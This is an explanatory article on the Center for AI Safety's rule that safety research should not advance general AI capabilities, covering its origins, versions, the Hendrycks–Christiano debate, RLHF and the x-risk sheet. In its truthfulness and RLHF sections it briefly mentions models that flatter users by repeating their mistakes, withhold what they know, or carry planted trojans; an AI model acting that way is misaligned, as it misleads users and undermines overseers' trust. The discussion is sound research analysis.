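# The Center for AI Safety's rule that safety research must not advance general capabilities

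## What the rule says and where it comes from

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a US nonprofit that studies how to make artificial intelligence safer and helps other researchers do the same. Its director, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, has held since at least 2022 that people who work on AI safety should avoid making AI systems more capable. Under the milder form of this rule, safety research should improve safety more than it improves general capabilities, and under the stricter form, it should not improve general capabilities at all. Hendrycks and his co-authors put both forward as suggestions to fellow researchers, and CAIS follows a related but differently worded policy when it picks its own projects.

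The Center for AI Safety describes its mission on its *About us* page as reducing "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", and lists Hendrycks as executive and research director and Oliver Zhang as co-founder. It conducts research, runs courses, competitions and fellowships, advises policymakers and companies, and maintains a computing cluster that about 20 research labs use. It also lists a public statement on AI risk, with some 600 signatories, among its achievements.

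### Capabilities, safety metrics and benchmarks

The rule compares two quantities, and neither has an obvious definition. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes general capabilities through examples, such as a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its ability to make a sequence of decisions in typical environments, and its reasoning on typical problems. (X-risk is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.) A language model that solves more school mathematics problems after a change in its training has probably gained in general capabilities. The word "typical" is there because of the no free lunch theorem, which proves that no learning method beats any other on average over all mathematically definable tasks. "General" therefore has to mean competence across the kinds of tasks people actually set.

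A safety metric is a number that stands for some safety property. One such property is anomaly detection, the ability to notice that an input is unlike what a system normally handles. Researchers often score it with AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen anomalous input than to a randomly chosen ordinary one. A detector that guesses at random scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

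A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. TruthfulQA, for example, is meant to measure a safety property. It consists of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and in its multiple-choice form a model scores by picking the true answer. A capability benchmark works the same way but is meant to measure only competence. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) write in *Safetywashing* that a benchmark both provides information about what models can do and sets up an implicit competition among model developers. The choice of benchmark matters so much for the rule because of this competition. If a field rewards higher scores on a "safety" benchmark, researchers will raise those scores by whatever means work, which may include making the model more capable.

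### Where the idea came from

The rule descends from a general principle about technology that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), an essay about threats to human survival. Bostrom argued that a feasible and commercially attractive technology will probably arrive whatever governments decide, and that a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating nanobot could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in which order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, this would favour vaccines and antiviral drugs over the agents of biological warfare. He counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, with an exception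 for those made by responsible countries.

Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom's 2002 essay when they write of improving safety "differentially", but they adopted only part of his principle. Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up beneficial ones, while the CAIS rule does not ask anyone outside safety research to slow down. At the time, he even listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and an early superintelligence could help with the other risks. The essay is therefore a source for the idea that the order of inventions matters, but it does not support the claim that safety researchers in particular should keep away from capabilities.

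The rule also needs an account of what safety work is. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave one for machine learning (ML) in a roadmap of four problems: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering ML systems, and reducing the hazards of deployment. Hendrycks and Mazeika later referred readers to this roadmap for concrete safety goals toward which researchers could measure progress.

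The rule took shape in 2022 in a series of forum posts by Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, then an undergraduate at Yale. The posts set out a research programme called Pragmatic AI Safety, and "minimal capabilities externalities" was one of its three pillars. The other two were the working methods of mainstream machine learning and attention to the social systems around the technology. Hendrycks and Woodside asked safety researchers to avoid, as far as possible, raising capabilities in the name of safety, and to show by measurement that they had avoided it. In economics, an externality is a side effect that the people who cause it do not bear or take into account. A capabilities externality is an increase in general capabilities caused by work meant to improve safety.

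*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* followed as a supplement to those posts. It contains the fullest statement of the rule, along with the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire for authors to assess their own papers. Its two authors listed their universities, Berkeley and Illinois, as their affiliations rather than CAIS, but the CAIS website now includes the paper among the organisation's research.

### The balance version and the strict version

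Hendrycks and Mazeika use three imaginary models to explain the problem. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety metric. Models B and C both score better than A, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C's are greater. They think B clearly improves safety but the effect of C is uncertain, since a more capable model may be safer in some respects and more dangerous in others.

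They then make two recommendations. The first, the balance version of the rule, is "we suggest that researchers improve the *balance* between safety and general capabilities", which they also describe as the ratio of the two. The second, the strict version, is for those who want to be "even more precautionary", but they suggest only that safety research "aim" to avoid capabilities externalities. They use their firmest wording for reporting, writing that researchers "must" report safety metrics and capabilities externalities together. On a literal reading of the paper, researchers are therefore required only to measure and report both, and the two versions of the rule are advice about what to do with the results.

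The balance version is less simple than it sounds, because safety and capability have no common unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among existing image classifiers each extra point of accuracy usually comes with two extra points on an anomaly-detection score. Now compare three new methods:

| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in detection score | Detection gain beyond the usual trend |
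|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| New training method | +1 | +5 | +3 |
| New detector | 0 | +3 | +3 |

Hendrycks and Mazeika say that safety research should improve safety more than "it would have been improved by default". The larger model fails that test, because it delivers only the detection gain that usually comes with higher accuracy. "More than" cannot mean a plain comparison of points, because the larger model would then pass, since two is more than one. Rescaling either score would also change the verdict. The new training method passes the balance version of the rule but fails the strict one, while the new detector passes both.

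The remark about the default supports only the balance version, though they offer it as the reason for the strict one. The new training method improves on the default by as much as the new detector does. The strict version also needs the premise that the extra point of accuracy is itself a risk worth avoiding.

They also limit the rule to safety researchers, who should leave advancing capabilities to others and work with them "collaboratively rather than adversarially". They say that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that humanity will eventually need them to reach its full potential.

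### "Safetywashing" and the wording after 2022

The word "safetywashing", which appears in the title of the 2024 study, spread from a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), published on 1 July. Adam Scholl adapted it from "greenwashing", in which companies make themselves or their products look less harmful to the environment than they are. He expected the same to happen with safety as AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) attracted money and attention. His example was a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Hendrycks replied in the comments that safetywashing was the reason for x-risk sheets. Scholl may not have been the first to use the word, since another commenter remembered hearing it often among people in AI ethics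 in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. Scholl replied that he had searched before writing and had not found much.

Scholl used "safetywashing" for misleadingly presenting a project as good for alignment, on any pretext. Ren and colleagues' 2024 study gave the word a narrower, more technical meaning, which is presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. The confusion can arise "intentionally or not", so the term no longer implies that someone is at fault. The study defines the opposite of safetywashing, differential safety progress, as technical improvement that disproportionately benefits a system's safety properties relative to its other attributes.

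Nine of the study's twelve authors gave CAIS as an affiliation, and Hendrycks contributed the idea, so people in and around CAIS were developing the organisation's own rule. They describe the 2022 paper as a philosophical discussion with "narrow empirical analysis", and they added measurement on a large scale. The 2022 paper had asked researchers to check their own methods, while the new study checked the field's benchmarks and found that scores on around half of them correlated closely with general capabilities.

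The wording also changed. In 2022 the rule was advice about how to do safety research. In 2024 it became part of the definition of AI safety, which, for the purposes of machine learning, is a set of research goals "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". This definition excludes any goal that nobody can separate from capability by measurement, which is stricter than calling its effect "less clear". The study's recommendations are less strict. They are that new safety evaluations report how closely they track capability, that designers look for safety properties that do not track it, and that developers claim better safety only where they have made differential progress. These all belong to the balance version of the rule, and none of them requires a safety method to leave capabilities unchanged.

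The mildest wording of the rule is in CAIS's teaching material. CAIS's *Field Building* page lists the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics and Society* among its projects. The summary of the textbook's section *Safety and General Capabilities* tells researchers to "pay attention to" capabilities externalities and to "aim to differentially accelerate safety". The summary thus presents the balance version as an aim and does not include the strict version. The accompanying review answers restore the half of Bostrom's principle that the 2022 paper left out, defining differential technological development as speeding up safety features while slowing more dangerous ones.

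### What CAIS says it does now

CAIS still states a version of the rule on its website. It appears under "Guiding Principles" on the *AI Safety Research* page, which lists papers up to September 2026. To improve safety differentially, CAIS says, it does "not pursue" research that "improves safety as a result of improving a model's underlying general capabilities". The policy is unhedged, but it binds only CAIS.

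CAIS's current policy also matches neither the strict version nor the balance version exactly. It rules out pursuing safety by way of capability, which excludes the larger model in the table and clearly allows the new detector. The new training method is harder to classify. Three of the five points it adds to detection are not explained by the usual trend, but it also makes the model more accurate. The strict version would exclude it for that reason. CAIS's sentence, read literally, would not, provided the main safety gain comes from something other than the rise in accuracy. The stated purpose, to improve safety differentially, supports the same conclusion. The policy is therefore closer in content to the balance version than to the strict one, though its tone is firmer than anything in the 2022 paper.

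## Why safety research should leave general capabilities alone, and who disagrees

The case for the rule begins with a possibility that is easy to overlook: a researcher can raise a safety score without making anyone safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue in continuous prose, but their reasoning comes down to roughly five steps:

1. Greater general capability can make an AI system safer, and it can also make it more dangerous.
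2. A method can raise the score on a safety metric by raising general capability.
3. A higher safety score alone therefore does not show that the method has reduced the overall risk.
4. Plenty of people already work on capabilities, while many safety problems get little attention.
5. Safety researchers should therefore report both effects, and work on improvements that capability research would not bring anyway.

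They defend the first step with an old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, inquisitive, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest, just or kind. A more intelligent model will avoid some of a weaker model's failures, and it might help people make wiser decisions. It could also do more damage if someone used it maliciously or its operators lost control of it.

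The evidence for the second step is a set of techniques that improve both safety and general capabilities. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before it learns a particular task, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. An agent with a better internal model of the world can achieve more and is less likely to cause accidents it failed to foresee. An agent that plans further ahead can do harder tasks and may avoid actions it cannot undo.

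A system's safety score might improve while its risk rises. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a formula from hazard analysis in which risk is hazard × exposure × vulnerability. They use the multiplication signs only to indicate that the factors interact, but ordinary multiplication is enough for an example with invented numbers. Suppose a new training method makes a system 20% less vulnerable to attack but also more capable, so that its worst failures become 30% more severe. The risk is then 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times what it was, or 4% higher, even though the robustness score has improved. If the failures had become only 10% more severe, the risk would have fallen by 12%. The robustness score is the same in both cases, so a researcher cannot tell from it whether the risk rose or fell.

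Model C in the three-model example has this problem because both its capability and its safety score are higher, whereas model B has only a higher safety score. If an ordinary model as capable as C would have reached the same safety score, the researcher has mislabeled capability research as safety research.

The first three steps are a good reason to report both numbers, but they don't show that anyone should avoid capability gains. A mixed effect may still be good on balance, and someone who thinks that more capable models are usually safer could accept all three steps and still prefer C to B. Only the fourth step gives safety researchers a reason to leave capabilities to others. Hendrycks and Mazeika judge research problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness (how few people work on them), and they consider it obvious that capabilities are not neglected. One more person in a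 crowded field adds little, even if the field does only good. This is a reason to pick projects like B, but a much weaker reason to turn down a project that improves safety a great deal and capability slightly. The strict version of the rule rejects such projects, and it needs further support to justify that.

### User preferences and truthfulness

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the argument to two goals that many people consider part of safety, and the 2024 study later tested benchmarks for both.

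One goal of safety research is to make AI systems do what their users prefer. Companies have long collected such preferences to improve search engines, advertising, recommendations and machine translation, without calling it safety research. More recently, researchers have trained language models on people's preferences among summaries, answers and pieces of code. People prefer a correct summary to a muddled one and working code to broken code, so a model that learns to satisfy them is likely to become more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika object to describing such task preferences as "human values". They recommend that researchers instead model more lasting values, such as the intrinsic goods of pleasure, knowledge and friendship. That would narrow what the model learns, but a system meant to promote people's well-being would still have to predict how its actions will affect them,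 and better prediction is a general capability.

The other goal is truthfulness, which Hendrycks and Mazeika divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is accurate if its beliefs are correct, and calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. It is honest if it reports what it internally represents as true. Suppose a model learned the wrong date for a battle and gives that date when asked. It is honest but inaccurate, and correcting it means teaching it more history, which is capability work. If a second model represents the right date internally but repeats the user's mistake to agree with them, making it honest would correct the answer without teaching it any history. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others.

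The truthfulness example is the more useful of the two because it shows that the rule need not exclude a whole subject. A researcher can often divide a mixed goal and keep the part that capability research neglects. Researchers would have to test how cleanly the parts separate in practice, since one training run may well change all three together.

### Three objections and the replies

Hendrycks and Mazeika answer three objections. One, raised by some researchers, is that certain long-term safety problems require models that reason better than existing ones, so safety research has to advance capabilities first. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that existing models are enough to study many neglected and tractable problems, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field build stronger models and use them when they arrive.

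This reply relies on the difference between using a capability and advancing it, which matters more as models become able to help with research. A safety researcher who has an existing commercial model write code for an experiment, or look for faults in another model, is using a capability someone else developed, which even the strict version of the rule allows. A team that trains a model to be a better researcher so that it can do safety research is advancing a capability. Hendrycks counts "researching" among the general capabilities, and a model that has learned to plan experiments on deception can presumably plan experiments on faster training too. So the objection is strong only when a safety problem is urgent and needs a more capable model than other developers will soon supply. Hendrycks has allowed for roughly this exception, saying that if safety progress ever became impossible without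 gains in capability, there would be more reason to accept them.

Other groups say that because their motives are the purest, they must race ahead and build powerful AI before less careful competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "highly dubious" that any group could reliably hold a large lead over the whole field. They add that even if one could, spending the same resources on safety research might reduce risk more, but they don't estimate how much either option would reduce it. The racing argument is a case for deliberate capability work, whereas the rule mostly concerns side effects, so a researcher could reject racing and still think the strict version of the rule goes too far.

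The remaining objection is that safety work creates false confidence, which leads companies to deploy models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many companies clearly had no serious safety effort at the time, but that the field should guard against a false sense of security in future. This is the least satisfying of the three replies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety method cuts the chance of an accident in each deployment from 2% to 1%, and the company then deploys the system in twice as many places. The expected number of accidents stays the same. If the company deploys it in three times as many places, the number rises by half. Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post, models it mathematically and covers cases in which riskier use cancels some, all, or more than all of the benefit of safety work.

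Model B is no more capable than model A, but a company may still put it to riskier uses if it looks safer. The strict version of the rule does not prevent this. In a later discussion, Hendrycks answered that cutting useful safety work for fear of a false sense of security would be the wrong policy in any industry. That is a fair defence of doing safety research, but it leaves open how much looking safer leads to riskier use.

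### The exchange with Paul Christiano

Hendrycks gave his fullest reasons for the strict version in an online argument that began with remarks by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In January 2023, Altman told the interviewer Connie Loizos that people wrongly treat capabilities and alignment as separate directions. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, posted on LessWrong, he called them "almost the same thing" and said that progress on capabilities had let developers make their systems safer, and vice versa.

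A critic in the comments under the transcript disagreed with both Altman and the CAIS rule. The critic was almost certainly Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Another commenter credited the critic with "early work on human feedback", and Christiano made the same arguments in a post published under his own name on 25 January 2023.

Christiano argued against Altman that the greatest danger comes from AI systems that try to cause harm, so what matters is how safe a system is by the time it reaches a given level of capability. Replacing weak systems sooner with strong ones does not help, because the weak ones were never going to kill anyone. He accepted that smarter systems make fewer blunders, such as crashing a car or misreading a military situation, but he thought these errors were a small part of the potential harm from OpenAI's work. Hendrycks agrees with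 him up to this point, since model B's advantage over model A also comes from comparing systems at equal capability.

They disagree about what to do about side effects. Christiano thought avoiding all safety work that also improves capabilities would be a bad idea, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety and get only small delays in return. His main examples were robustness, which is reliable behaviour under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce outputs that people would rate highly.

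Hendrycks replied that plenty of safety topics have no such side effects. He listed transparency, anomaly detection, most work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs that an attacker has designed to cause mistakes) and work on trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model). He conceded that the underlying goal is to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, which is the balance version of the rule. But he wrote that this is "not the best decision-making policy" and that in practice researchers should aim for minimal side effects.

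Philosophers distinguish between a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, and a decision procedure, which people use to choose. Someone may believe that a lie is right whenever it does more good than harm and still follow a flat rule against lying, because people who judge case by case tend to decide that their own lies are justified. Hendrycks thinks safety researchers are in a similar position. They are uncertain about the effects of their work, they have large incentives to make models more powerful, they reason in their own favour, and their employers compete with one another. He added that safety research has to grow to include many people, and that a field that large needs an explicit and measurable goal. Letting researchers pursue particular capabilities whenever they expect this to reduce risk later would, in his view, be too loose.

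### How much a mistake would matter

Christiano defined a project's value as its safety progress minus X times the amount it speeds up AI, where X is the harm from one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety. An invented example shows why this is attractive and why Hendrycks distrusts it. Suppose project P would add 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability, while project Q would add 3 units of safety and no capability. P is then worth 10 − X and Q is worth 3, so P is better whenever X is below 7. The strict version allows only Q. The balance version also allows P, unless one unit of capability usually brings ten units of safety by default.

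Now suppose that the people who proposed P were wrong about their own project:

| Position | P's true safety gain | P's true capability gain | P is better than Q if X is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Capability gain underestimated tenfold | 10 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Safety gain overestimated twofold | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Both errors | 5 | 10 | 0.2 |

If X is 1, P is worth 9 in the first row, three times as much as Q. In the second row P is worth nothing. The decision therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured, and on estimates from people who would like to go ahead. The main practical advantage of the strict version is that it needs neither, because a team only has to ask whether capability rose.

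The ratio that Hendrycks and Mazeika mention does not solve the problem. If it compares gains, Q's ratio has a zero denominator, so Q ranks above every project that adds any capability. So would a project that added a hundredth of a unit of safety and no capability. If the ratio compares totals, and safety and capability both start at 100, P raises it to 110/101, or about 1.09, and Q raises it only to 1.03. They write "so to speak" when they introduce the ratio, and it is best taken loosely. Christiano's subtraction at least makes explicit how much a gain in capability counts against a project.

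Having many researchers does not by itself favour the strict version either. A hundred projects like P would bring 1,000 units of safety and 100 of capability, and a hundred like Q would bring 300 and 0, so P is still better whenever X is below 7. Hendrycks's point about a large field works only if researchers' mistakes lean in one direction, which they may well do. Under a rule that allows small side effects, teams that underestimate theirs will go ahead, and teams that overestimate theirs will stop or choose something else. Underestimates will then be overrepresented among the projects that go ahead, even if researchers are unbiased on average.

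Christiano disagreed. He compared the emphasis on capabilities externalities to deontology, which forbids certain acts whatever their consequences, and thought that most of the good arguments for deontology did not apply here. He wanted the safety community to estimate the externalities, and offered a rough estimate himself. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even 10% more people working directly on capabilities might speed it up by only about 3%, because they would crowd one another and because progress depends so much on computing power. If a dangerous level of AI were otherwise ten years away, 1% faster progress would bring it about five weeks closer. On these figures, it is hard to justify giving up most of the safety gain from a project like P.

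He described the estimate as an a priori argument and said that the facts of a particular case could overturn it. Hendrycks thought InstructGPT, a language model that an OpenAI alignment team had worked on, was such a case. He argued that it helped ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have, which made Google more competitive and drew billions into the race for more powerful AI. Both men could be right, because a small average effect is compatible with a few projects having very large effects, and a cautious rule exists mainly for those projects. But a rule that treats a tiny side effect like a large one is crude, and closer scrutiny of projects that might change what companies can sell could achieve much of the same benefit with fewer drawbacks.

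Christiano also thought people were blaming the wrong step. OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public at its own expense, but he said Anthropic had trained a very similar conversational model long before and used it for research with almost no publicity. He would push back on companies that generate hype to their own advantage, but not on the research that makes a product work.

On deliberate capability work he was much closer to Hendrycks. He was "significantly more sympathetic" to the view that safety researchers should not hurry to build bigger models in order to study safety problems sooner. He found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for doing so unpersuasive, though he did not think the question was clear-cut. He reasoned that researchers can still make most of the easy discoveries a stronger model allows when such a model arrives anyway. He did not think this applied to research that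 advances capabilities only as a side effect, because a researcher who avoids such work indefinitely never makes the discoveries it would have produced.

### Commercial value and general capability

Much of the disagreement comes from using "capability" to mean both what a model can do and how much use people can get out of it. Christiano pointed out that unreliability keeps companies from using machine learning in many products, so any robustness research that works in practice makes those products more valuable. Similarly, confident false statements were a major obstacle for a company like Google, so a method that made models more honest by preventing them would be worth a great deal. He complained that people used "capabilities" for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term.

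Hendrycks answered that he does not equate general capabilities with commercial value. He uses the term for a long list of broadly useful abilities, including prediction, reasoning, planning, efficiency, data compression and self-improvement. He accepted that a system which looks safe is more likely to be sold, and that even a pure safety improvement could therefore bring dangerous AI closer. He thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also objected that, by the same logic, people should stop discussing existential risk, because that also draws attention and investment to AI.

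The distinction makes the rule easier to apply, because researchers can measure accuracy but hardly anyone can predict what a method will add to a company's sales three years later. It also means the rule can miss work that accelerates AI through commercial success. Hendrycks's best example is partly a case of this, since he blames InstructGPT for accelerating AI through a popular product, a worried competitor and a rush of investment. He can still count that work as a breach because his list of general capabilities includes "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness". But a method that stopped models from inventing facts, without making them know any more, might set off the same chain of events without breaking the rule.

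His list raises another difficulty, because on his view no topic belongs to safety permanently. He argued that work on adversarial robustness counts as safety research because it makes image classifiers more resistant to attack and somewhat less accurate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. If it ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he said, capability researchers would take it up, and safety researchers "should then instead work on other things". What counts as safety research therefore depends partly on what the rest of the field would do anyway, which fits the argument from neglectedness well. This result is odd for anyone who thinks of safety as a property of systems, because a method could stop counting as safety research while still protecting people from the same attacks.

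In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) note that alignment work is important both commercially and for safety. They suggest that governments and other institutions acting in the public interest support specifically the alignment work that reduces risks from accidents or misuse. A funder using this test could back a valuable method that also makes a product more attractive, whereas the strict version of the rule would allow this only if the method did not advance general capabilities.

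### Whether RLHF was worth its side effects

Both sides return to RLHF because it came out of alignment research and became part of commercial products. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post on the method's weaknesses, records that Christiano was first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped RLHF. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on it from 2017 to 2020.

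He mainly argues that researchers cannot get far with harder alignment problems until they have built the basic solution. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. Once RLHF existed, people could observe its failures in real systems. More ambitious proposals also use its components. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge and are then trained on the judge's verdicts.

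Christiano then responded to the charge that RLHF speeds up dangerous AI by making products more useful. He thought that training models to imitate good answers worked almost as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as its value became obvious. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against taxation. He also thought delay might backfire, because if people underestimate AI for a few years and then discover all at once what it can do, investment may jump and progress may become more abrupt. He would rather that the first training runs for AI powerful enough to transform society cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room for a sudden increase. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems that were close to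 dangerous, so he cared more about approaching that point slowly than about reaching it late.

Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But Christiano was judging his own work, and Hendrycks expects motivated reasoning in such judgments.

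A commenter on the post gave a very different estimate, that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to something like $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had such an impact because the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and that people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought that a version trained on good example dialogues would have caused much the same excitement. He also objected that if every notable decision at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were credited with an effect that large, the total would far exceed the investment being explained.

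The commenter's second complaint is harder to dismiss. By the commenter's account, people who defended RLHF in earlier arguments had mainly denied that it would remove an obstacle to commercial products. They had not argued that others would do the same work anyway, and had even thought it plausible or likely that the work would not happen without them. Christiano replied under the post that he thought someone else would probably have built RLHF. He said that John Schulman's team, which he believed had made ChatGPT, would have done the same or something equally good. The defence then works only if the earlier start helped safety research more than it helped product development. That is possible, because follow-up work on alignment could begin sooner while the products would have come soon afterwards anyway, but it is a much narrower claim than that RLHF made AI safer.

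*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a forum post that quotes Christiano's post, replies directly to the argument that it matters little who pushes capabilities if others will soon do the same. It argues that the downsides of advancing capabilities are much larger than they appear, and that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify doing so. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Christiano asks critics of RLHF to show with numbers that the acceleration was large, and his opponents ask him to show that it was small. Both sides' numbers are guesses, and they differ so widely that the conclusion depends largely on which side has to prove its case.

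Christiano wrote that research needs an argument that it helps with important failures, such as models that apparently know something and do not tell their users. He did not claim that work on RLHF is always good for safety. His position is close to the balance version of the rule, but he rejects the further step of avoiding work because it might lead to a useful product.

### Interpretability and what to publish

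Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It seems ideal for the strict version of the rule, since understanding a model does not in itself change it. Hendrycks wrote that he could not name any advance in a leading model's accuracy that had come from interpretability, and called it a reliably beneficial area. Christiano thought the side effects on capabilities were "often far from zero", and would be largest for the work that explained the most about how models function. Another participant expected interpretability researchers to inspire better model designs, and cited a December 2022 paper as an early example.

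Christiano was not very worried about that prospect, because he thinks clever ideas have contributed little to AI progress compared with spending more money on larger models. To the extent that safety-minded people had sped up capabilities, he attributed it almost entirely to OpenAI's decision to train the large language model GPT-3, and the people who made that decision intended it to advance capabilities.

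Whether to publish depends on which of these expectations is right. If interpretability has never improved a leading model, publishing everything does no harm, and secrecy would only keep the results from other safety researchers. Hendrycks in any case rejected the argument that safety research should be kept to a select few because it might attract attention to AI. If the participant who expected better model designs is right, researchers have some reason to hold back findings that show how to build a more efficient model, while still publishing those that help detect deception. The two kinds of findings will often be hard to separate, because an explanation of how a model stores facts could help people both catch it lying and make it learn faster.

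The strict version doesn't help much with this choice. Researchers following it check whether their method raises general capabilities, but an interpretability paper may leave the model it describes unchanged. Any gain would appear later, in a different model, after someone else had read the paper.

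## How a single research project is checked against the rule

To check a new safety method against the rule, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure two things. The first is how much the method improves its safety metric, such as a detector's AUROC or a classifier's accuracy under attack. The second is the method's effect on "correlates of general capabilities", which are scores that tend to rise as a model becomes more broadly competent, such as accuracy on ImageNet or the reward an agent collects in Atari games. Researchers can use both results to judge whether the method satisfies the balance version of the rule. More cautious researchers can also check whether capabilities stayed roughly the same, as the strict version requires.

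### Comparing with the usual trend

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the test with a plot of ImageNet accuracy against anomaly-detection performance. Among models trained in the ordinary way, more accurate ones tend to detect anomalies better. A method therefore has to detect anomalies better than is usual for models of the same accuracy. One method in the plot makes a model more capable but no safer than it would be by default. The plot also shows that researchers can improve anomaly detection without substantially increasing capability.

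Suppose a baseline classifier has 80% accuracy and a detection score of 85, and the detection score normally rises by one point for each percentage point of accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Detection score | Score expected at that accuracy | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Method X | 80% | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Method Y | 84% | 89 | 89 | 0 |
| Method Z | 76% | 84 | 81 | 3 |

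The differential gain is the change in the safety score minus *b* times the change in the capability score, where *b* is the number of safety points that usually come with one point of capability. Here *b* is 1. If a paper reported only detection scores, Y's gain of four points would look nearly as good as X's gain of five. Including accuracy shows that Y's gain is no more than a better classifier would have produced.

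A team also needs to look at the raw safety score, as Method Z shows. Its detector is slightly worse than the baseline's, but the method still has a positive differential gain because its accuracy has fallen so far. Hendrycks and Mazeika's procedure excludes Z because they want a method to improve the safety metric itself.

The result for Y also depends on an estimate of *b*, the number of points detection normally rises per point of accuracy. If *b* is 0.5, the expected score for Y is 87 and its differential gain is 2. If *b* is 1.5, the expected score is 91 and the differential gain is −2. X gains 5 whatever the value of *b*, because its accuracy has not changed. Real models also scatter around the trend, so a differential gain of one or two points may be chance. A team whose method does not change capability avoids most of these problems, which is a practical argument for the strict version.

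The check also depends on the choice of safety metric. In the fifth Pragmatic AI Safety post, Hendrycks and Woodside advise against using the Brier score as the main summary of calibration. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. A model that is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the first model's Brier score is 0.16 and the second's is 0.09, because the second is more accurate. A researcher could report this drop as better calibration when only accuracy had improved. Metrics that measure calibration error alone would show no change.

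Choosing a capability score is harder, because no single test covers all general capabilities. A method might leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged and still help other researchers train models faster, or improve planning in a system that nobody tested on planning. The x-risk sheet is partly a way to catch such side effects.

### Questions 9 to 14 of the x-risk sheet

The x-risk sheet has fifteen questions. In the first eight, authors describe how their work might reduce existential risk and how well it is likely to hold up. Questions 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities, and question 15 is for clarifications. Authors answer questions 9 and 10 in writing. For each of questions 11 to 14, they tick a box if the description applies.

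| Question | What the authors answer | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Overview | How the work improves safety more than general capabilities | Work for which nobody can make that case |
| 10. Red teaming | One way the work could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer | Drawbacks that authors might otherwise leave out |
| 11. General tasks | Whether it advances tasks that capability researchers usually work on | Obvious capabilities externalities |
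| 12. General goals | Whether it helps research on prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or similar abilities | Externalities that reach beyond the task in the paper |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Whether cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people | Safety goals that are close to general intelligence |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Whether safety improves along with other capabilities, or because of them | Relatively large externalities |

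Question 13 is the most unusual because it relies on evidence about people. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat humans as existing general intelligences, and take a strong link between a skill and general ability in people as some evidence of a similar link in AI. This is an easy way to screen a goal before anyone has trained a model, but the analogy is loose. For example, skill at mental arithmetic correlates with general ability in people, but a pocket calculator is excellent at arithmetic and can do nothing else.

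Hendrycks and Mazeika write at the top of the form that no single answer is decisive, and they set no number of ticks at which a paper fails. Question 9 does not require the two measurements either, since they allow authors to argue instead that the work improves safety and has no appreciable capabilities externalities. The sheet can therefore cover work that has no model to test, but a paper can also include a completed sheet without any capability scores.

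### Adversarial training and Jiminy Cricket

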